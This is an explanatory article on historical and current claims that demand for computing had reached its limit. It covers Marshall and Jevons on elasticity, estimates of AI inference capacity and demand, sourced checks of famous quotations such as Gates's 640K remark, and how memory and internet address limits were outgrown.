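# Predictions that computing demand had reached its limit, and what they imply for AI inference

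## What it means to say there is enough computing

A saturation claim is a statement that demand for some computing resource has reached, or will reach, a level beyond which more supply would be of little use. The resource can be processing power, memory, storage or bandwidth (the rate at which a connection carries data), and recent claims are most often about the chips that run artificial intelligence. People have made such claims through most of the history of electronic computers, in both careful estimates and offhand remarks. It is hard to tell afterwards which of them were right, because "enough computing" can refer to several different quantities.

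Forecasters want to know whether past growth in demand helps predict future growth. Investors have more at stake, since capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Regulators are concerned with compute governance, which means regulating AI by monitoring, limiting or allocating the chips and data centres it runs on. Their leverage depends partly on chips staying scarce.

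Most current claims concern AI. Developers train a model once, and then they or their customers run it to produce output, which is called inference. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes the growing weight of inference in the economics of AI to the fact that training is a one-off cost and inference a recurring one. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers normally charge by the token. The chips first process all the input tokens together and store intermediate results for each. They then write the output one token at a time, using the stored results at every step, so a longer input means more computing for each output token. This matters for agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human oversight. An agent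 calls a model repeatedly without a person prompting each call, and it usually sends along a growing record of its work. Single answers can take more computing too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers have adopted inference-time scaling, in which a model spends extra computation on a question before it answers.

### Capacity, usage, demand and need

Capacity is the most a resource can deliver, whether or not anyone uses it. Usage is the amount people consume. Demand at a price is the amount users would buy at that price if nobody rationed the supply. Need is a vaguer term that can mean either what people would want if cost didn't matter or what somebody else thinks they ought to want.

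In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall used household water to show how far the amount people use can differ from the amount they need. Where people bought it by the pailful, poor families sometimes cooked with the same water twice and washed very sparingly. Where pipes brought it at a low metered rate, many people washed about as much as they liked. Where they paid a fixed annual charge, they used water for every purpose until they wanted no more. Their need for cleanliness was the same in each case, so an observer who took the pailful figure as the amount people need would have built a reservoir too small for a piped supply.

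For AI, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has figures for the first three quantities. It estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about two-fifths of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download. The estimated capacity is 20 billion output tokens a second if each request holds 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000, and 500 million at 128,000. The two longer inputs represent agent use. An outside estimate puts usage at about 5 billion tokens a second across all providers, probably including input tokens. The paper estimates that demand at current prices is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The top of that range assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use $300 of tokens a day. That is reportedly the most that some Apple engineers may spend, so the assumption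 treats a spending limit as actual spending.

The world has more than enough chips for its software engineers if their requests are short. With the longest requests, it has enough at the low end of the demand range but would need eight times as many at the high end.

### The five parts of a checkable claim

Nobody can check a claim that there is enough computing unless it specifies the resource, the unit, the users, the price and the date by which it should hold.

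A claim that there is enough computing has to specify the resource, because a system can run short of one while another sits idle. In AI inference, processing input mostly uses a chip's arithmetic circuits, while generating output mostly uses the connections to its memory. A data centre can therefore have spare arithmetic capacity and still be unable to take another customer. The two resources also grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimated annual growth at 3.4-fold for arithmetic capacity and 4.1-fold for memory bandwidth.

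Whether a prediction about computing demand proves right can depend on the unit. Suppose someone had predicted in May 2025 that use of Google's Gemini app would not triple within a year. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that monthly users had risen from 400 million to over 900 million, while daily requests had grown more than sevenfold. The prediction was therefore right for users but badly wrong for requests. Tokens are a third possible unit, but a misleading one. An objection in The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* applies to all token totals: they mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor guide to how much people use a product or what they get from it.

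Users and price are best considered together, because a lower price brings in different people. Marshall illustrated this with invented figures for peas in a town market. The last column here shows his prices multiplied by his quantities.

| Price per lb (pence) | Rich buy (lb) | Middle class buy (lb) | Poor buy (lb) | Total (lb) | Total spent (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,200 |
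| 6 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 2,500 | 1,700 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1½ | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

A merchant who surveyed this market at twelve pence would have found demand for 100 lb, all of it from the rich. At one and a half pence, the town buys a hundred times as much, and half of that goes to people who bought none at either of the two highest prices.

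Computing poses a further difficulty because the product keeps changing. At the prices Epoch AI used, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. A claim about demand "at today's price" should therefore refer to a quality-adjusted price, the price of a fixed level of performance.

The date matters because growth is uneven. Google's monthly token count doubled between May and June 2025, to 980 trillion, then rose by another 320 trillion by the autumn. It was above 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, although someone who looked only at the months from June to autumn 2025 could reasonably have predicted a plateau.

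A claim with all five parts might read: "By December 2027, the chips in service will be able to produce more output tokens a second, on requests of 25,000 tokens, than paying customers worldwide would buy at one dollar per million tokens for a model of stated ability." This wording is clumsy, but the claim can be checked. Anyone checking a looser claim has to infer the missing parts from context, and should say which ones were guesses.

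### Three kinds of claim

A design limit is a maximum that engineers build into a machine or protocol, such as the number of address bits (the binary digits used to number locations in memory or machines on a network). A famous example is the 640 kilobytes of memory that the original IBM PC left for programs. Designers set such a limit at what they think will be enough, or sometimes only at what they can afford, and the two are easy to confuse decades later. A design limit can be tested by finding out when, if ever, users reached it.

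An estimate of market size is a prediction of how many units people will buy. It can be sound at the prices of its time and badly wrong a few years later, so whether it failed depends on whether its author meant the market at that time or at any time in the future.

The claim that capacity has outrun demand needs the most evidence. In its strong form, it means there is a glut, or capacity that cannot find buyers at a price that repays its cost within its useful life. Idle machines do not prove a glut, since most systems keep some capacity in reserve for busy hours. Falling prices do not prove one either, because better technology also lowers prices. Busy machines do not rule one out, because their owners may be selling below cost, which is a real possibility in AI. *Jevons Paradox and Internet Centrality*, an essay from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, expresses a strong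 suspicion that the largest technology companies are building AI data centres mainly to establish themselves before rivals can, and only secondarily to meet demand. It offers no measurements for this. But if it is correct, high usage at today's prices is weak evidence of what customers would buy at prices that covered the investment. That investment is large. Pichai expected Google's capital spending to reach $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, about six times the 2022 figure.

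A prediction of a shortage should include the same five parts, because it is also a claim about capacity and demand. For example, Epoch AI found that proxies for token demand were growing about tenfold a year while capacity was growing 3.4-fold, and concluded that a shortage was likely near.

### Jevons and the coal question

Induced demand is use that appears because a resource became cheaper or more plentiful. For example, widening a road brings more traffic, some of it from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Induced demand excludes growth that rising population or income would have brought anyway. The Jevons effect is stronger and rarer. It occurs when people learn to use a resource more efficiently and total use rises, because new use more than offsets the saving.

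The name comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who published *The Coal Question* in 1865. Many people in Britain feared that the coal mines would run out, and a common reassurance was that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply. Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that economical use meant less use. He reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average tons each one consumes. If blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and demand for it grows. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the existing ones save. Jevons added that even when this doesn't happen within one industry, its progress stimulates others that also burn coal.

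Jevons drew his evidence from history. Thomas Savery's early steam engine lost so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it; in Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Thomas Newcomen's engine wasted less, and could sometimes drain a mine at a profit where coal was very cheap. Jevons estimated that engineers made the engine at least ten times as efficient between 1769 and 1859. Its use spread well beyond pumping, and by 1856 steam supplied about 85 per cent of the power in the United Kingdom's textile factories. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its earlier level while total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output rose more than thirtyfold.

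The Scottish case does not show how much of the iron trade's growth came from the hot blast, the fuel-saving technique in question. A passage that Jevons himself quotes credits it with only "some part" of that growth. Jevons also excluded household coal, about a third of consumption, from his argument because he thought savings there would mostly last. People who cite him tend to forget this limit. His forecast that more economical use of coal would keep raising consumption held for about half a century, then failed. British coal output peaked in 1913, as APNIC notes, and eventually fell to levels last seen in the 1700s.

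### Elasticity and its dividing line

Whether new use outweighs a saving depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Price elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity they buy for each one per cent fall in price. If one per cent off the price brings two per cent more sales, then in Marshall's definition the elasticity is two. Economists often assume for convenience that the elasticity, written ε, is the same at every price, which gives

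Q = A·p^(−ε)

where Q is the quantity, p the price, and A a constant that sets the size of the market. Total spending, S, is price times quantity:

S = p·Q = p·A·p^(−ε) = A·p^(1−ε)

When ε is above one, the exponent is negative and spending rises as the price falls. When ε is below one, spending falls even though people buy more, and when it is exactly one, spending stays the same. If the price falls tenfold, for example, customers with an elasticity of 1.2 buy nearly 16 times as much and spend 58 per cent more. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about three times as much and spend less than a third of what they used to. The elasticity for Marshall's peas is between 1.7 and 2.4 at each step, so spending rises all the way down the table.

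The Jevons effect has the same threshold. Suppose a task takes c units of computing at a price of w each and has no other cost. Customers order A·(wc)^(−ε) tasks, so total computing is c times that, or A·w^(−ε)·c^(1−ε). Halving c therefore raises total computing only if ε exceeds one.

The threshold for ε is higher when a task has costs other than computing. If computing makes up half of what a task costs, a one per cent saving in computing lowers the price by only half a per cent, so ε has to exceed two. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on organisations that use AI to evaluate work, similarly argues that the relevant price is the total cost of a usable result, including the cost of fitting it into the work and reviewing it.

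A constant ε is only an approximation. Marshall thought elasticity was high at high and middling prices, declined as the price fell, and faded away once buyers had all they wanted. Sugar in England had already become so cheap that even working-class households bought little more when its price fell again, so a saturation claim about sugar would have been correct. He also thought demand is most elastic for things with many different uses. Computing has as many uses as almost anything on sale, which supports the expectation in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency mining that doubles as useful computation, that demand for inference is strictly elastic. But water also has many uses, and Marshall believed people could satisfy all of them. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) reports measured elasticities for cloud computing from about 0.5 to 1.2, a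 range that spans the threshold of 1 between inelastic and elastic demand.

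## Checking that a famous prediction was made

The best-known claims that computing demand had reached its limit are one-line quotations, usually cited to show how badly experts underestimate the need for computing. USENIX's *Who said that*, a slide from a computing conference, lists three: Thomas Watson of IBM on a world market for "maybe five computers" (1943), Ken Olsen of Digital Equipment Corporation on home computers (1977), and Bill Gates of Microsoft on 640 kilobytes of memory (1981). Researchers have looked for the originals and found no record of any of the three from the year given on the slide. Each story has some real basis, but the actual predictions were narrower than the quotations and usually less wrong.

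### From quotation to graded claim

The check starts with the earliest dated source. Quotations get shorter and more definite as people repeat them, so one version printed near the event is better evidence than any number of later copies. The year attached to a quotation proves little, because later writers often added it.

The next step is to restore the prediction's qualifiers by looking for the five parts of a checkable claim (resource, unit, users, price and date). People who retell a prediction tend to drop the users and the date, which makes a cautious estimate for one product sound like a claim about all time.

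Whether the speaker confirmed or denied the remark also matters, although neither is conclusive. Speakers forget, and they can easily deny something embarrassing. An admission carries more weight than a denial because people have less reason to invent their own mistakes.

A claim that someone made a prediction can get one of three grades. It is "documented" if a record from the time gives the substance of the prediction, or if the speaker confirmed it on the record. It is "reported later" if it rests on someone else's account from years afterwards. It is "unsupported" if only repetition connects the prediction to the speaker. The exact words and the underlying prediction can get different grades.

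### The 640K remark

The IBM PC came out in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, and it left 640 kilobytes of memory for programs. The saying "640K ought to be enough for anybody" is usually dated to the same year. Shapiro (2010), in *Quote*, a message to fellow quotation researchers, traced it back through the trade magazine *InfoWorld*. In an editorial of 29 April 1985, James E. Fawcette quoted Bill Gates on the decision to set the limit at 640K: "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory". On 14 November 1988, George Morrow wrote in the same magazine that Gates had once said 640K "was more than anyone needed", and that Gates was wrong. The famous wording, with "anyone" in place of "anybody", appeared on 1 January 1990 in a timeline of the PC industry, which linked it to the launch of the PC. This may be why the saying is dated to 1981.

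In under five years, a remark about what Microsoft used to think became a flat pronouncement. Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, reads the 1985 version as a matter-of-fact statement of early thinking about memory. But *InfoWorld* did not report when or where the remark was made, so even that version counts only as a later report.

Gates has denied the famous line about 640K several times. "I've said some stupid things and some wrong things, but not that," he said in 1996, in an answer reprinted in ABC News' *The Quotable Bill Gates* (2008). He complained, correctly, that nobody ever gave a citation. He also said that the PC was at one point going to have 512K and that "we kept pushing it up". According to *Did Bill Gates say the 640k line* (Ghory, 2007), he went further in 1996 and claimed that Microsoft had known 640K would be "adequate for only four or five years".

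Gates's earlier accounts contradict this. The University of Waterloo Computer Science Club's *1989 Bill Gates Talk on Microsoft* is a recording of a lecture he gave in Canada, in which he discusses the decisions of 1981 about 22 minutes in. One reply to Lincity (2011), a question-and-answer thread titled *Did Bill Gates say 640k ought to be enough for everyone*, transcribes the passage: "I felt like I was providing enough freedom for 10 years." He added that people began to see a real problem after only about six years. In the Smithsonian Institution's *Transcript of a Video History Interview with Mr. William "Bill" Gates*, which followed an award he won in 1993, he similarly said that 640K was ten times what programs had had before, and that "to my surprise" people were complaining within five or six years.

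The 1989 account deserves more trust than the 1996 denial because it is seven years closer to the events and Gates admits a misjudgement in it. The Smithsonian interview, which also predates the denial, is consistent with the 1989 account. Ghory made a similar argument against the denial but did not determine whether the quotation was genuine. The story about 512K doesn't support either side, since an engineer could push for more memory and still expect the result to last a decade.

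Gates could not choose the limit freely either. The PC's processor could address 1,024K. He told the Smithsonian Institution that he had given the bottom 640K to programs and kept the upper 384K for uses such as video and built-in software. In a conversation with Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that Microsoft had wanted a chip with a much larger address range and sent IBM to Motorola for one. Motorola could not meet IBM's schedule. The 640K limit therefore reflects which chip was available in time as well as how much memory anybody thought sufficient.

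The claim that Gates said "640K ought to be enough for anybody" in 1981 is unsupported. His prediction that 640K would last about ten years is documented in his own words, and it was wrong by about four years. According to the Centre for Computing History's museum note *640K ought to be enough for anybody. Bill Gates 1981*, users found 640K far too small within five years, and the past tense of the 1985 editorial suggests that some had noticed even sooner.

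Gates also gave a growth rate that explains the miss. StorageNewsletter's *History 2001* reprints more of his 1996 answer, in which he said that the memory mainstream software needs roughly doubles every couple of years. If programs in 1981 already filled the 64K of the older machines, they would have needed ten times as much after about 3.3 doublings. At two years each, that is 6.6 years, close to what happened. The limit would have lasted ten years if needs had doubled every three years instead. A designer could reasonably have guessed that slower rate and made the same mistake as Gates.

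Memory needs kept growing. A programmer who quoted the Waterloo talk in Coding Horror's *24 Gigabytes of Memory Ought to be Enough for Anybody* had put 24 gigabytes in a desktop machine, nearly 40,000 times the old limit. That would refute a claim that 640K was enough for all time, but Gates's documented prediction extended only to 1991.

### Five computers and the IBM 701

The Watson story has much weaker support. Thomas J. Watson Sr., who was then running IBM, supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." Shapiro, in *Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market "For About Five Computers"*, found no source earlier than a 1981 book of mistaken predictions, 38 years later. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) cites a San Diego newspaper column that dates the remark to 1958 instead. Some versions credit Watson's son and successor, Thomas Watson Jr. The IEEE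 Computer Society's biography of the elder Watson calls the line "probably apocryphal", and it is best graded as unsupported.

The elder Watson did have doubts about electronic computers, which may be why the remark sounds like him. IBM called its first one, which later became the IBM 701, the Defense Calculator. Infostory's *From The Archives* (2011) cites a company historian who thought IBM chose the name partly to appeal to the elder Watson's patriotism and partly to avoid the word "computer".

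IBM's explanation is that somebody garbled a report about the 701. At the stockholders' meeting of 28 April 1953, Watson Jr. described how the company had taken a paper plan for the machine to some 20 organisations that might use one. IBM expected five orders and got 18. The documented figure of five is therefore the number of orders IBM expected from one sales trip for one model.

IBM also had a higher estimate. Jones (1994), a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, writes that in January 1951 an assistant to Watson Jr. proposed building up to 30 of the machines. IBM settled on eighteen, shipped them all between December 1952 and June 1954, and then assembled a nineteenth from spare parts for the US Weather Bureau. Nineteen is nearly four times the five orders IBM expected from the trip but about a third short of the 30 in the proposal, so whether IBM underestimated or overestimated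 its market depends on which estimate is used.

Some of the 18 orders that Watson Jr. remembered bringing home may have been expressions of interest that became firm orders later. IBM had ten orders from government and defence customers within a month of the April 1952 announcement, and nearly 20 a few months after that, according to its company history.

IBM's estimate of the 701's price was further off than its estimate of the number of machines. Jones gives the original rent as $8,000 a month, but a fully equipped 701 ended up costing $17,600. Customers honoured their contracts anyway. *History of Computer Communications* quotes Watson Jr. as recalling, "We could double the price and still not drive people away." The customers were a small group with expensive problems. Aircraft manufacturers took seven of the nineteen machines, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Catches Up*.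 Their demand was close to fixed over that range of prices.

The 701's successors reached a much larger market. IBM sold 123 of the 704, which was almost three times as fast as the 701 and cost about $2 million. The 650 rented for less than $4,000 a month, under a quarter of the full 701 rent. IBM originally forecast that it would sell 50 of the 650, but the Computer History Museum puts production at nearly 2,000, about forty times the forecast. This is the largest error here, and it is much better documented than the remark about five computers.

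Prince of Songkla University's *February 17*, an entry in a computing-history calendar, cites Gordon Bell, who headed engineering at Digital Equipment, as saying that Watson's 1943 prediction, if he had made it, would have held for about ten years. The delivery dates fit this fairly well, since the fifth IBM 701 reached Douglas Aircraft on 20 May 1953. The prediction would have failed somewhat earlier, though, because IBM's rival UNIVAC had won the US Census Bureau's business in 1951.

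### A handful of computers for a whole country

In the usual story, Howard Aiken, who built some of the earliest large calculating machines at Harvard, said that perhaps a dozen computers would serve the world, with eight or ten of them in the United States. In other versions the number is six, or even two or three. The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen checked the documents and confirmed, in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (1998), that Aiken did once say one or two "computers" would be enough. But Aiken was talking about one special kind of use, not everything the United States might want to compute.

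Aiken's documented number is smaller than most of the legendary ones, so on its own it makes his prediction look worse. But he had a particular use in mind, so the total number of computers in the country cannot show that the prediction failed. That would take a count of the machines needed for that use. Cohen judges that the remark was not as incorrect as it might at first appear.

Two similar predictions are attributed to British scientists. Sciencebase suggests that the idea behind the Watson line may have started with Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). In 1946 he thought it "very possible" that "one machine would suffice to solve all the problems" that the whole country put to it. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* quotes a 1950 estimate by Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician. He said there was a computer at Cambridge,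 one at Manchester and one at the NPL, and added, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all."

The calendar from Prince of Songkla University dates Hartree's remark to 1951 and gives the number as three. Neither source for Hartree's remark cites a document from the time, and neither does Sciencebase for Darwin's. Until someone produces one, both claims rest on later reports. Darwin's words include a hedge, and Hartree's "I suppose" suggests he was guessing aloud rather than forecasting sales.

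Hartree's guess was not outlandish for its time. Jones counts about twenty electronic stored-program computer projects worldwide in January 1951, so four for Britain would have been a fifth of them. But the estimate turned out far too low, and Hartree himself had helped to create one of the users it left out. In 1947 J. Lyons & Co., a catering firm, was looking for a way to handle its enormous volume of administration and accounts. Hartree invited its representatives to Cambridge, and the meeting led Lyons to develop LEO, its own version of the university's machine and the first computer to run commercial business applications. Hartree's list consisted of universities, a national laboratory and Scotland, and asking scientists what they needed to calculate would not have identified a customer like Lyons.

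### Ken Olsen and the home computer

Ken Olsen, co-founder of the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, supposedly told a World Future Society convention in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the sentence to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of expert blunders, which credits a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former Digital employee, in a footnote. O'Toole (2017), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, reports that Shapiro searched *Time*, where many people say the remark appeared in 1977, and other sources but did not find it.

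Ahl gave other accounts as well. In his magazine article *Digital* (Ahl, 1984), engineers showed Olsen's committee two prototype personal computers at an internal meeting in May 1974. The committee split and left the decision to Olsen, who thought a personal machine was pointless for anyone who could dial in to a PDP-10, a powerful computer that many users shared over telephone lines. In a book serialised later in 1984, Ahl presents a plan for personal computers, and Olsen sees no reason for anyone to want a computer in the home. Every version depends on Ahl, who isn't a neutral witness because he wanted Digital to build a personal computer and Olsen stopped it. All of the accounts are therefore graded "reported later".

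In a January 2000 interview with Edgar Schein, who was writing a history of the company, Olsen called the quotation ridiculous. He said he had kept computers at home almost from the start and that his wife played Scrabble on them. He explained that he had been mocking the idea of a computer that ran the whole household, so that anyone who took food from the refrigerator at night would have to enter it or upset the meal plans. Snopes, a fact-checking site, accepts this explanation, and the Los Angeles Times (2011) mentioned it in his obituary.

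The explanation may well be true of something Olsen said in Boston, but it doesn't fit the 1974 meeting, where he turned down a proposal for an ordinary personal computer. Still, if Ahl's account of that meeting is accurate, Olsen expected people to want plenty of computing and to get it from a shared machine, so he wasn't claiming that demand had reached its limit.

His best-supported wrong prediction was about personal computers in offices. In 1983 *Business Week* quoted him as saying that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", because users wanted to share files and have more than one person on the system. The quotation counts as documented, with the caveat that O'Toole had seen it only in a search-engine snippet and asked for someone to check the printed page.

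Sales went against Olsen's prediction about business almost at once. Ahl reports that Digital sold 69,000 personal computers in the first nine months of 1983, and cites an industry analyst who estimated that IBM was outselling it by more than ten to one. According to a company history from Digital, it had a little over 90,000 computer systems of all kinds in operation after its first twenty years. Digital's personal computers cost $3,500 and up, and Olsen saw industrial users as the main customers, so these sales are evidence about his prediction for business but little evidence of whether households wanted computers in 1977.

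### What is left of the usual lesson

| Speaker | Legend | Best-supported version | Grade of that version | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 640K is enough for anybody (1981) | 640K would last about ten years | Documented | Complaints after five or six years |
| Watson | World market for five computers (1943) | His son expected five orders for the 701 from one sales trip | Documented | 18 orders from the trip, 19 machines built |
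| Aiken | About a dozen computers for the world | One or two for one special kind of use | Documented | Total computer numbers do not test it |
| Hartree | Three computers for Britain | Perhaps four for Britain | Reported later | Far too low; a catering firm built its own |
| Olsen | No reason to have a computer at home (1977) | Personal computers would fail in business (1983) | Documented, pending a check of the page | Digital alone sold 69,000 in nine months |

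The famous predictions look worse than they were because people repeat them without the users and dates they referred to. With those details restored, Gates was off by four years in a ten-year forecast, Watson Jr. was off by a factor of nearly four on one trip, and Aiken may not have been wrong at all. Errors of that size are common in business planning. They suggest that forecasters should widen their ranges, but they don't show that computing demand is unpredictable, and they don't support the usual lesson that anybody who says there is enough computing will look ridiculous in a few decades.

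Still, nearly all the errors that can be scored are underestimates. That is weak evidence by itself, since people collected these remarks because they looked wrong. The way the forecasters went wrong is more interesting. IBM sounded out twenty organisations that might want a 701 and came within a factor of four, but it missed by a factor of forty on the 650, which rented for much less. Hartree thought of places that already did scientific calculation and overlooked accounts departments. Olsen's customers shared minicomputers, and he assumed that others would want to do the same. All three resemble a merchant who surveys Marshall's pea market when the price is twelve pence and only the rich are buying.

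The 650 is the example to cite against a claim that the market for computing is nearly full, because it has a forecast, a rent and a production figure, and the forecast came from the company with the most to gain from getting it right.

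## Scoring the limits built into memory and network addresses

Design limits are better evidence of how well people foresee demand for computing than quotations are. A specification gives the limit as an exact number with a date, so it doesn't change in the retelling. Engineers also have good reason to set it carefully, because a machine that runs out of room loses its maker sales and leaves its customers with years of awkward programming. The evidence is still biased toward machines and protocols that did better than their designers hoped, because only a successful design attracts enough users to reach its limit.

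The clearest cases are the lengths of memory and network addresses. An address of n bits can distinguish 2^n locations. If each byte of memory has its own address, 16 bits can cover 65,536 bytes (64 KB), 24 bits can cover 16 MB and 32 bits can cover 4 GB.

Each limit's score is the number of years from its adoption to its first workaround or replacement. A workaround gets some users past the limit while keeping the old address format, and a replacement is a new format. The measure is harsh because the first workaround usually serves a few demanding customers while everyone else still has plenty of room. Its advantage is that workarounds have dates, whereas a limit such as the PC's 640K would be hard to score from complaints alone.

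### The PDP-11

Digital Equipment Corporation, Ken Olsen's company, introduced the PDP-11 minicomputer in 1970 with 16-bit addresses, which limited a program to 64 KB of memory. The designers knew that minicomputers tended to run short of addresses, and in their design paper that year they listed limited addressing first among the weaknesses to remedy.

*Computer Structures* (1975), a review of the PDP-11's design by the Digital engineers Bell and Strecker, called it "extremely embarrassing" that the machine had needed memory management only two years after the design paper. Memory management is hardware that translates a program's addresses into a larger set of physical addresses, so that a machine can hold more memory than any one program can address. The review considered too few address bits the only mistake in computer design that is difficult to recover from. All of Digital's earlier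 designs had made it, and only the PDP-10 had lasted ten years before its address space needed a change.

Memory management didn't help when a single program was too big. *The Long Road to 64 Bits* (Mashey, 2006), a history by a computer architect who worked on the 64-bit transition, notes that the PDP-11/70 of 1976 could hold 4 MB. But one program could use only 64 KB of instructions and 64 KB of data, so programmers had to cut large programs into pieces. Digital started designing a 32-bit successor, the VAX, in 1975 and released it in 1977. The PDP-11's score is therefore two years to the first workaround and seven to the replacement.

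### How many address bits a year

Bell and Strecker also explained why the limit arrived so soon. Memory prices were falling by 26 to 41 per cent a year, and many customers spent about the same amount on each new system (a price elasticity of about one). Each time the price halved, they bought twice as much memory and needed one more address bit. Bell and Strecker estimated that this happened every two or three years, but their price figures imply a halving every 1.3 to 2.3 years.

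Suppose memory grows by a factor g every T years. The address bits it uses up each year are

b = log₂(g) / T

and a limit of n bits lasts

L = (n − m) / b years

where m is the number of bits that the largest memory in use already needs. Mashey's figure is that memory chips grew about fourfold every three to four years. Fourfold growth takes two bits, so b is between 2/4 and 2/3, or 0.5 to 0.67 bits a year. Thirty-two extra bits should therefore last between 48 and 64 years.

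The rule does well on the VAX. The PDP-11/70 could hold at most 4 MB of memory, which takes 22 bits to address, so the VAX's 32-bit addresses had ten bits to spare. Ten bits should last 15 to 20 years, which from 1977 means until somewhere between 1992 and 1997. According to Mashey, customers were buying servers with more than 4 GB, the most that 32 bits can address, in 1994.

Digital made a similar calculation at the time. In their 1998 retrospective, *What Have We Learned from the PDP-11*, Bell and Strecker recalled assuming that addresses would need one more bit every 18 months. Sixteen extra bits gave 24 years, so they expected 32-bit addresses to last until 1999. The largest servers needed longer addresses by 1994, while ordinary PCs could manage with 32 bits for several years after 1999. This was a very good forecast of computing demand over a quarter of a century. The VAX itself fell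 behind because simpler processor designs ran about twice as fast, not because its addresses were too short.

### From 32 bits to 64

Manufacturers could see the 4 GB limit coming, but many still responded late. MIPS, a processor company where Mashey worked, had decided by late 1988 that its next design had to be truly 64-bit, and announced it in 1991. Many people thought this was crazy or at least premature, but Mashey thought it came just in time for software developers to catch up with memory sizes. He had an interest in defending the decision, but the servers of 1994 support his view.

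The wider data path in the first 64-bit microprocessor added at most 5 per cent to the chip's area, but adapting software took years because C programs relied on assumptions about the size of numbers and addresses. In 1992 engineers from rival companies met to agree on sizes for 64-bit machines but split into three camps, each with an analysis of real code showing that its own choice would break the least. Mashey estimated that a company typically needed two to three years to get from its first 64-bit machines to a full set of 64-bit system software, and several more before it could stop selling 32-bit systems. Microsoft released a 64-bit Windows XP for ordinary PCs in 2005, 13 years after the first 64-bit microprocessors shipped. By 2006, 4 GB of memory could cost less than $400, and for years some people had been able to buy memory that they could not conveniently use.

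Mashey also points out that many 32-bit programs are adequate and can stay that way indefinitely. A claim in 1990 that 4 GB was enough for a program would have been right about most programs, then and for a long time afterwards. It would have been wrong about databases and scientific computing, and the whole industry eventually moved to 64 bits because of users who needed more memory.

### Internet addresses

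The internet's designers set its address limit twice in three years. Every packet of data carries the address of its destination. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn proposed the first version in *A Protocol For Packet Network Intercommunication* (1974), using eight bits of the address to identify the network and 16 to identify the computer within it. They wrote that a limit of 256 networks "seems sufficient" for the foreseeable future, and that 65,536 addresses were more than sufficient for any one network.

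Cerf (2010), in *legacy /8*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, explained the reasoning behind the limit of 256 networks. He and Kahn assumed that networks were national in scale and expensive, so there wouldn't be many. Ethernet, which connects the computers in a building cheaply, then existed only at a Xerox research centre. Local networks later became popular, and after seven years the official specification, *Internet Protocol* (1981), replaced the limit by splitting addresses into three classes, for a few very large networks, a moderate number of medium ones and a great many small ones. The class for small networks alone had room for about two million. The limit failed the way Hartree's estimate of Britain's computers did, because Cerf and Kahn had counted the kind of network that already existed and missed a much cheaper kind.

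By 1981 the whole address had grown to 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion devices. Cerf chose that length in 1977, when he ran the internet programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, after his engineers had argued for about a year over 32 bits, 128 bits and addresses of variable length. He thought 128 bits wasteful, and variable lengths meant extra processing for every packet. *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?* (Cerf, 2019) gives another reason: he didn't want to build and test another packet format. In a 2008 panel discussion, transcribed in *Vint Cerf on the Origins of 32-bit IP Addressing*, he said that 32 bits had been "enough for an experiment" and that even the Defense Department didn't need 4.3 billion of anything. He expected to design a production version if the experiment worked, but wrote in *IPv4 address size debate* (2009) that "we sort of neglected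 that step."

Cerf gave these explanations at least three decades after the decision, when addresses were clearly running out, and calling the network an experiment makes the choice look more reasonable. But his accounts agree with one another, and the number is not in dispute.

Cerf recalls that by 1990 it seemed clear that the 32-bit space would run out. In 1993 engineers replaced the three classes with blocks of many sizes, so that an organisation too big for a small block no longer had to take one of 65,536 addresses. This workaround gives the 32-bit address, now known as IPv4, a score of 16 years. *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol* (Bradner and Mankin, 1995) then presented the chosen successor, which had 128-bit addresses and became IPv6.

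Forecasts of when IPv4 addresses would run out were very accurate. A textbook chapter, *Internet Protocol Version 6*, reports a prediction that they would run out between 2005 and 2011. The NRO, which coordinates the regional address registries, announced in *IPv6 adoption at critical phase* on 3 February 2011 that the central pool was empty. Computerworld's *No more IPv4 addresses* (2011) called the more recent expert predictions of 1 February a bull's-eye.

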